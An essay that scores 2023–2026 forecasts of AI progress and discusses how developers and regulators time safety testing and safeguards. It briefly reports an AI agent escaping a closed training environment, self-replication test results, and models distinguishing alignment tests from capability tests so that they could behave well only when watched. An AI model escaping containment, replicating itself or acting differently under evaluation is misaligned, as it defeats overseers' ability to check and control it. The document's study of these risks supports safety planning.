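AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes a survey of AI researchers run in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. One question asks when AI will solve a long-standing unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. In the 2023 round, the answer was 27 years, or about 2050, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers gave a median of about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, with a computer-checked proof.

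The researchers' median forecast for a solution was 2054, 29 years away, but the solution came after 21 months. If they thought a solution equally likely in each year that the problem remained open, their median implied about a 4% chance of one by September 2026. Events with a 4% chance do happen, but forecasters gave similarly low odds to several other results in mathematics that then arrived.

Other groups came closer, but their forecasts were still well off. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the first report from the institute's standing panel, gives a median 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, such a problem by 2040. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) admits he put the chance by December 2027 at 7%. He names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who predicted such progress. Schmidt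 made his forecast in July 2025, and Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

### Todd's scoring of 18 months

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, published that tally in October 2026. It covers superforecasters, the public, AI experts, company leaders and himself. He concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress, especially superforecasters and the public, and that only company leaders had overestimated it, by a small margin.

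| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours reached in April |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's annualized revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
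| Frontier companies' annualized revenue, end of 2026 | Todd: $225 billion | Open; he thinks it may be too high |

LiveCodeBench Pro changes its problems regularly, which may be why Todd's figure is higher than the 33% that the institute reported.

In March 2025, Todd published an article arguing for a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and readers accused him of believing company hype. He now thinks about three of the article's projections for the end of 2026 were on track and three or four were too slow. He also made formal forecasts in August 2025, which he describes as rushed. For three of them, the outcome fell within his stated range, and two were much too slow.

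The tally is unavoidably limited because most of its questions are about benchmarks and revenue, which are easy to score, and few concern harm. He judges that he and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effect from AI on employment or economic output by now. The headline result doesn't show that people were far more accurate about the economy than about test scores.

### Named forecasts and their outcomes

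The table adds individual forecasts, including sceptical ones. In several cases the verdict needs explaining.

| Made | Forecast | By early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Amodei: in two to three years, AI could enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks | Unsettled |
| Late 2024 | Elon Musk: AI more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025 | Too fast |
| January 2025 | Amodei: AI better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027 | Open |
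| March 2025 | Amodei: AI writing 90% of code in three to six months | Too fast as worded |
| March 2025 | Anthropic: powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 | Open |
| Early 2025 | Greenblatt: plausible case for eight-hour time horizons by August 2025 | Too fast: 2 hours 17 minutes |
| July 2025 | Schmidt: AI would solve major open mathematics problems | Correct |
| July 2025 or later | Marcus: Schmidt's forecast was "pure fantasy" | Wrong |
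| August 2025 | Greenblatt: time horizons would double about every 170 days | Somewhat too slow |
| Mid-2025 | de Neufville: language models may be the wrong tool for forecasting | Wrong, by his own later account |
| October 2025 | OpenAI: an automated research intern by September 2026 | Depends on the meaning of "intern" |
| January 2026 | Cotra: a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 | Close so far: 27 hours |
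| March 2026 | Cotra: more than 100 hours by the end of 2026 | Probably too fast |

In 2023, Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee that extending the trend suggested "a substantial risk" that AI would fill in the missing steps of making a biological weapon. The period his forecast covered ended in July 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI both strengthened their precautions in 2025 as though the danger had arrived, but the Active Site trial found no help for novices. Neither the precautions nor the trial settles whether he was right, because he predicted a risk and not an event. His later forecast about models that can survive in the wild is unresolved for similar reasons.

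Sam Altman announced the research intern as an internal goal and said OpenAI might fail to reach it. A goal is weaker than a forecast, since a company may set a goal it expects to miss. Interns do well-specified research and also design new evaluations. By September, models had done a great deal of well-specified research, but METR's researchers still found none of the models' designs for new evaluations useful.

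Ryan Greenblatt is the clearest case of a forecaster who was too bullish and then overcorrected. In January 2025 he gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029. After GPT-5 fell short of the fast progress he had thought plausible, he cut this to 15% and expected time horizons to double every 170 days. METR's latest estimate of the doubling time is about 110 days. His forecast was closer to the best single result. Starting from GPT-5's horizon on METR's revised tasks, his rate gives about 24 hours by November 2026, and METR measured 27 hours, though on a new set of tasks.

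Cotra seems to have raised her forecast too far in response to one startling result. In January, her median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 60% chance of a result between 15 and 40. After Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, she wrote in early March that this forecast was much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. The 27 hours reported in late November is close to her January median. At METR's current rate, public models would need almost seven more months to reach 100 hours. Her March forecast could still come true on internal models, and any verdict is provisional because METR has changed its tasks.

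Robert de Neufville, a professional forecaster, wrote in 2025 that the best models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He expected this to last because language models produced few insights of their own. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he says his claim was probably true at the time, but his reason for expecting it to last no longer holds. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar view in July. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points a question, down from 20 points in spring 2025. The 0.26-point gap could easily be due to chance.

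Sceptics' forecasts are harder to score because many give no date. Marcus set no deadline for the wall he described in 2022, whereas the plateau implied by Ge and colleagues' curve was specific enough to be proved wrong. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* gives a date in its title, so its forecast cannot be scored yet. It argued partly that progress since GPT-3.5 had been slow and incremental. That claim looks much less plausible now, but the forecast could still be correct.

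### Why most forecasts were too slow

Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. First, in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, this one judgement affected nearly all his forecasts, so when the fast trend held, those forecasts were all too low. Choosing the midpoint was sensible, because growth rates often fall back towards their long-run average. The expert panel's implied seven-month doubling time in April 2026 is harder to defend, because by then the faster trend had lasted two years.

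His other mistake was to treat every percentage point as equal progress. When AI solves very few of a benchmark's problems, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. At higher scores, the odds of success are a better guide than the percentage. Suppose a score rises from 2% to 11% in six months, which multiplies the odds by six. If the odds keep multiplying by six every six months, the score will be 42% a year after the start and 82% after 18 months. Adding nine points every six months gives only 20% and 29%.

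Using the wrong scale explains forecasting errors for scores near the bottom of a test's range much better than for scores in the middle. FrontierMath scores rose from 24% at the end of 2024 to 40.7% a year later. Extending that trend to the end of 2026 gives 57% if the gain is measured in percentage points and 60% if it is measured in odds. The best score had already reached 94% by September 2026. Even a forecast that used the right scale and the latest data would have been far too low, so progress on that test did speed up.

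New methods are the most likely reason for such jumps, and forecasters have trouble allowing for ones that do not exist yet. When the MATH contest began, the only published results came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, which used none of the techniques that let a model work through a problem in steps. A year later, superforecasters in the 2022 tournament made the same mistake. They initially put the chance that the best MATH score would pass 55% in 2024 at only 5%, although a model reached 50% in the summer of 2022.

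Steinhardt reviewed why his forecast for the MATH benchmark was too low. He had listed possible sources of improvement and expected only some of them to succeed, for a total gain of about 14 points. Nearly all of them succeeded, and the score rose by more than that. He had also left out one source, that larger models would be trained on more data. Forecasts that add up only known sources of improvement tend to be too low because they omit the unknown ones, so Steinhardt suggests giving explicit weight to an "other" category.

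Some forecasting errors had more ordinary causes. The AI Digest's survey gave respondents a months-old revenue figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Tripling the old figure gives $14 billion, and tripling the newer one gives $19 billion. The actual result was $30.4 billion, so the outdated figure accounts for about a third of the shortfall from $14 billion. On Cybench, some respondents thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that might attract scrutiny, but the companies published them.

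### Whether fast progress flatters the bullish

A forecast that AI will do something in 2054 can be proved wrong before then, if AI does it sooner, but it can't be proved right until 2054. An early tally of settled forecasts can therefore include both hits and misses among forecasts for near dates such as 2026, but only misses among those for distant dates. The researchers' forecast for mathematics has already turned out wrong, while their later dates for other tasks are still unresolved.

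The results on these questions also share a cause, so they shouldn't be counted as independent evidence. Suppose a bullish forecaster gave an 80% chance of fast progress in a given year and a cautious one gave 30%. If progress is fast, the evidence favours the bullish forecaster by 2.7 to 1. If they had given the same probabilities on ten independent benchmark questions, and all ten showed fast progress, the evidence would favour the bullish forecaster by about 18,000 to 1. But if one improvement in training raised all ten scores, the ratio is still close to 2.7 to 1. For the same reason, the six rows in Todd's table contain perhaps two or three independent surprises.

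How accurate forecasts look also depends on when they are checked. In August 2025, GPT-5 had just been released, horizons were well short of the fastest predictions, and cautious forecasts would have looked more accurate than bullish ones. Fourteen months later, the result had reversed. The difference may shrink over a longer period. In the 2016 round of the researcher survey, 352 experts estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their estimates with what had happened about six years later and judged the experts as a group "just right".

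The slow forecasts were still not good. Over four years and several separate groups of questions, experts and superforecasters repeatedly gave low odds to results that then occurred, and a scoring effect cannot explain the Olympiad gold medal or the spring 2026 time horizons. But the record supports expecting faster progress than forecast only for scores on tests with checkable answers. Forecasts of practical effects missed in both directions, with revenue well above the forecasts and laboratory help and public concern well below them.

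Forecasters' accuracy over a year or two also doesn't show who is right about the larger dangers. In the 2022 tournament, the institute found almost no correlation between people's short-run accuracy and their estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100.

### What company leaders' interests imply

Leaders of AI companies benefit from predicting early dates, which attract investors and recruits, but they also see unreleased models and internal trends that outsiders do not. Todd found that leaders were only slightly too optimistic over these 18 months, which suggests that their inside knowledge influenced their forecasts more than their incentives did. To correct for the optimism, he suggests that when a leader predicts something within six months, readers should expect it in six to 18 months.

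Forecasts look more suspect over a longer period. In a comment on Todd's earlier article, *The case for AGI by 2030*, a reader complained that in 2023 Amodei predicted something like human-level AI in two to three years, and that in 2025 he was still saying two to three years. The same reader noted that Musk had promised fully self-driving cars within about a year nearly every year since 2015. If the predicted date moves back a year every year, the forecast doesn't help predict when the event will happen.

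The complaint is only partly fair to Amodei, because his 2023 remark was about a model that could pass for a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation, a much lower bar than the one he used later. But his later dates are inconsistent with each other. In the March 2025 interview, he said with 70 or 80% confidence that models as capable as Nobel Prize winners were two, three or "maybe four years" away. The same month, his company told the US government that it expected them in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes that Anthropic appears to be the only AI company with an official date.

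That date has at least not changed. *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress* quotes Jack Clark repeating it at the end of August 2025, when he described such a system as "buildable end of 2026" and running in many copies in 2027. Applied to Anthropic's 22-month forecast, Todd's rule would give a date anywhere from January 2027 to September 2030. The rule comes from much shorter forecasts, so the later end is little better than a guess.

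In early 2026 Amodei told Patel there was a 90% chance of a "country of geniuses" within ten years, and said he expected AI to handle software engineering end to end within one or two years. He was least sure about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. The forecasters' record is also weaker on such work. Outsiders most need evidence from outside the companies here, because Amodei relied mainly on what had happened inside Anthropic when he judged his own forecast about code.

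## Acting on a date that may be wrong

Developers have to act on forecasts before anyone knows which were right. A forecast affects how often they test their models, how far below a threshold they start to act, and when they begin building safeguards. For these choices, the earliest plausible date for crossing a threshold often matters more than the most likely date.

### How often to test, and how much margin to leave

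In six months, a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows 3.2-fold, while one that doubles every seven months grows 1.8-fold. A developer that tests every six months therefore has to assume that if a model's time horizon is at 31% of the threshold, its successor could exceed the threshold by the next test. At the slower rate, the figure is 55%.

The margin also has to cover the time it takes to build the safeguards and any error in the test:

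margin = 2^((months between tests + months to build) ÷ doubling time) × allowance for test error

Suppose building takes nine months and test results are typically off by a factor of 1.5, as in the earlier example about spotting a bend. To be 90% sure of not underestimating the system's capability, the developer should allow for the result being too low by a factor of about 1.7.

| Months between tests | Growth between tests, doubling every 3.6 months | Growth between tests, doubling every 7 months | Full margin, doubling every 3.6 months | Full margin, doubling every 7 months |
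|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 12 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 17 | 5.6 |
| 6 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 31 | 7.5 |
| 12 | 10 | 3.3 | 97 | 14 |

If the threshold is a working month of 167 hours, a developer that tests twice a year should start building when its models reach a horizon of 5.5 hours, assuming the faster doubling rate, or 22 hours, assuming the slower one. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours in November 2025, and public models reached 27 hours a year later. The choice of doubling time therefore changes when the developer should start by most of a year.

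For each month a developer cuts from its testing interval, it can start building a month later. But good tests take time. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened its interval from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing.

A margin based on a smooth trend also gives little protection when a capability arrives suddenly. In Palisade's self-replication tests, the success rate of Anthropic's best model rose from 16% to 81% in three months. The developer would do better to base the margin for such a capability on the step the model does worst.

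### When to start building

Suppose a forecaster's median estimate for when a threshold will be crossed is 24 months from now, with a 10% chance that it comes within 12 months and a 10% chance that it takes more than 48. Suppose also that safeguards take nine months to build. The table shows the latest month in which work can start, assuming the forecast follows a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

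| Chance of being ready in time | Safeguards must be finished by month | Work must start by month |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24 | 15 |
| 80% | 15 | 6 |
| 90% | 12 | 3 |
| 95% | 10 | 1 |
| 99% | 7 | Two months ago |

A team that wants a 90% chance of being ready has to start three months from now, a year earlier than a team that plans around the median. The start moves only one month earlier if the building time is also uncertain, with a 10% chance of taking less than six months and a 10% chance of taking more than thirteen and a half. Narrowing the forecast to a range of 16 to 36 months, with the same median, has a larger effect and would let work wait until month 7. If the safeguards took twenty months to build, as Anthropic's ASL-3 protections did, work should have started eight months ago.

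Forecasters can disagree by more than two years about the median date and still need to start preparing within five months of each other. In the AI Futures Project's August forecasts, the three forecasters' medians for the Automated Coder were November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030, but the dates by which they gave it a 10% chance of arriving were all between January and June 2027. For a 90% chance of having safeguards ready in time, if they take nine months to prepare, work had to start in April 2026 according to two of the forecasters and in September 2026 according to the third.

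The early end of a forecast is its least reliable part, because it concerns events that the forecaster thinks unlikely. Forecasters have repeatedly given low odds to AI advances that then happened. So if a forecaster gives a 10% chance that a capability will arrive by a certain date, a plan to be ready by that date probably has less than a 90% chance of being in time.

### The costs of being early and late

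How sure a developer should be of finishing in time depends on what each kind of error costs. If every month of being late costs L and every month of being ready too early costs E, the total expected cost is lowest when

chance of being ready in time = L ÷ (L + E)

If being a month late is nine times as bad as being a month early, the developer should aim for a 90% chance of having its safeguards ready in time. If it is 99 times as bad, the developer should aim for 99%. The formula assumes that each additional month of lateness adds the same amount of harm. That is reasonable if the developer stops and waits for its safeguards, since it mostly loses revenue and falls behind competitors. It fits poorly if the developer carries on without them, because a single catastrophe could outweigh everything else.

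Slowing AI development can hurt both the company that does it and people waiting for cures. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI wrote that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a closed training environment. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recalls that his father died of a disease that was cured only a few years later. If AI speeds up medicine, more people will die with every month of unnecessary delay. Amodei still argues for slowing down so that work on preventing risks can keep up.

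People may also stop listening after repeated early warnings. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's warnings have brought accusations of hype and "doomerism", and readers have complained that he keeps pushing back his dates for human-level AI. If a developer restricts its models every year for a danger that doesn't appear, regulators and its own staff may ignore the warning when the danger is real.

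The usual reply is that a warning of a 10% risk should turn out to be a false alarm nine times in ten. The chance that nothing happens in five years is 59% if the risk is 10% a year, and 95% if it is 1% a year. Five quiet years therefore favour the 1% estimate by only 1.6 to 1, which should somewhat reduce the credibility of a forecaster who said 10%, but not destroy it.

That defence works only for people who stated a probability. Someone who said only "within two or three years" can't later claim to have meant a 10% chance. It also helps to match the precaution to the evidence. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both added protections against biological misuse without proof that their models were dangerous, and both still released the models. If those were false alarms, the companies lost fairly little by acting on them. Better security for model weights is useful even if the forecast is wrong,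 whereas stopping all training for a year would be very expensive if the danger were distant.

### What policies and regulators require

The companies' first frameworks set numerical testing intervals. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for tests at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for every sixfold increase. At the 15-fold yearly growth in effective compute estimated earlier, those increases take about three, six and eight months. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also set time limits for models that improved through further training alone.

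AI companies have mostly dropped these fixed multiples. OpenAI's 2025 framework ties testing to new frontier models and to significant changes in existing ones. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds meant to show when a model might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. Setting them requires an estimate of how fast models are improving. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy calls for a risk report every three to six months, and the company published reports in February and August 2026.

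One reason to drop the multiples is that training compute has become a worse guide to capability. Epoch AI notes that pretraining took 90 to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, so a count of pretraining operations was a reasonable proxy for capability. Developers now also get large gains from later training and from data generated by other models, which regulations often leave out.

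Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, must estimate when they reasonably foresee having a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has already reached. The code is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on surveys and on forecasts made jointly with other companies. Signatories must also state the estimate's assumptions and uncertainties.

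This is almost the question Ezra Klein asked Amodei in 2024, but the public may never see the signatories' answers. They send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Under the code, they need to publish only summaries, and only when these are necessary to assess or reduce risk, so a company can comply without making any date public. The dates company leaders give in public, such as Anthropic's "late 2026 or early 2027" for powerful AI, don't refer to a risk tier. The estimates in the frameworks also depend on tiers that each company defines for itself and can change.

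The code also requires companies to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, summarizing their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, but it does not require them to estimate when that risk will arrive.

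### Predicting harm from cheap tests

Human trials of misuse take too long to repeat for each new model. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose using benchmark scores to predict the results. Their measure is the uplift ratio:

U = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without it

Researchers would run human trials on some models, fit a formula that predicts U from those models' benchmark scores, and apply it to new models. They would reserve further human trials for occasional spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift passes a preset limit. The benchmarks could differ by type of harm. For example, biology exams might help predict biological uplift, and tests of exploit writing might help predict cyber uplift.

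Because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm, Vaccaro and colleagues want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter, such as a fivefold uplift. They also want developers that claim a model is safe to show that its effect falls within a stated range, because a trial that finds "no significant difference" may have been too small to detect one.

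The proposal is sensible, but there is hardly any data to fit the formula to. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations, only one of which has released data. Several had 10 or fewer people in each group. For any single task, the list has uplift ratios for at most three models, and a formula with a constant and two benchmarks can fit three results perfectly even if neither benchmark predicts uplift. The results are also noisy. On drafting plans to acquire biological weapons, the Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card reported an uplift of 2.1, but a later trial of the same model found 1.5, which was not statistically significant.

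Benchmarks can also give misleading predictions of uplift. In 2025, o3 matched top virologists on a written test, so a formula based on such tests would probably have predicted a large uplift. However, the results of Active Site's laboratory trial that year give a ratio of only 0.79. The trial was too small to rule out a ratio above 1, but a formula fitted only to written tasks could not have predicted the result. The spot checks would therefore have to be frequent at first, which removes much of the saving.

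### Waiting periods between models

In November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined legislation that would depend less on knowing the date. One of its five parts is a speed limit on AI systems improving their successors. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it for research on future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which could grow over time according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

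Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The comparison is apt because the restriction tightens as progress speeds up, without anyone having to predict when the acceleration will come. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a 60-day wait leaves researchers using a model whose horizon is about a third shorter than the newest one's. If the doubling time fell to one month, the same wait would leave them with about a quarter of the newest model's horizon.

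The delay would still be modest. Gould and Bostock (2026) report in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that, in the AI Futures Project's model, a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly less capable than the one being held back. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gaining a full year would probably take a wait of about six months or more, since each day of waiting adds 2.6 days of delay in the 14-day case and 2.1 in the 60-day case.

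Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the project's own median estimates.

| Measure | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days, kept throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The figures for the longer wait assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company that improved its model in many small steps might never trigger the rule. The estimates also come from the forecasting group whose August model gave less than a 4% chance to the research speed-up that METR reported in November. They support the claim that the delay would last months more strongly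 than they support any specific number of months.

Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), calls this "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that the pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or slightly more, since Anthropic's other research continues.

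Both descriptions can be right, because they concern different effects of the pause. It hardly changes when dangerous systems will exist, but it gives Anthropic's security staff six more weeks to protect one model's weights before training starts, which is enough to catch up if they are six weeks behind. That extra time was the pause's main stated purpose, along with better alignment.

Lifland mainly disagrees about how much time is necessary. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, so it would require an international agreement. The AI Futures Project therefore wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate. It would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than block models at capability thresholds. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian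 states might build powerful AI first. A compute cap would not require a forecast or an agreed test of danger, but governments would need a way to check how each company uses its chips.

### Limits based on predicting text

On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Under their proposal, set out in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. They suggest measuring ability by perplexity, the measure of text prediction described earlier, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a week earlier that companies use perplexity along with other measurements.

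Constantin points out that the proposal sets no first limit, names no one to check compliance and specifies no penalty. In a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That fairly describes what the post commits OpenAI to now. But Pachocki had already published OpenAI's scores, and a company could not agree to a numerical limit without such data.

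Perplexity has remained informative while many benchmarks saturated, as Lorica notes, and Kaplan says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he objects to using it as a limit. His first objection is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, and *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, gives the figures behind it. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal version of the capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although o3 was ahead by about ten months of normal progress on the index.

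Kaplan also argues that a company could, at almost no cost, change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the finished model. A limit on pretraining would also encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track models' overall ability after training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

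The first objection rules out using loss alone, but not the whole idea, because Pachocki proposed using other measurements too. The second is harder to answer, because any published limit gives companies a reason to game the measure. Kaplan's alternatives also have problems, because METR's estimates of how much AI speeds up research cover a wide range and rest largely on evidence the public can't see.

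The companies would still need to forecast even if they agreed on a fixed limit. Suppose the limit were 0.1 below OpenAI's present loss. At the rate of improvement before February 2026, which Cotra and Denain put at 0.022 a year, OpenAI would reach it in four and a half years. At the later rate of 0.156 a year, OpenAI would reach it in less than eight months, shorter than the nine-month building time in the example above.

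To pass the limit, the company would then have to show that its safeguards work. OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but tests of behaviour are becoming harder to trust. METR's *Notes* page summarises a November study by Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor, who compared 19 alignment tests with 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to distinguish the alignment tests from the capability tests, often because the test environment looked fake. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could therefore pass the check at the limit, when the result matters most.
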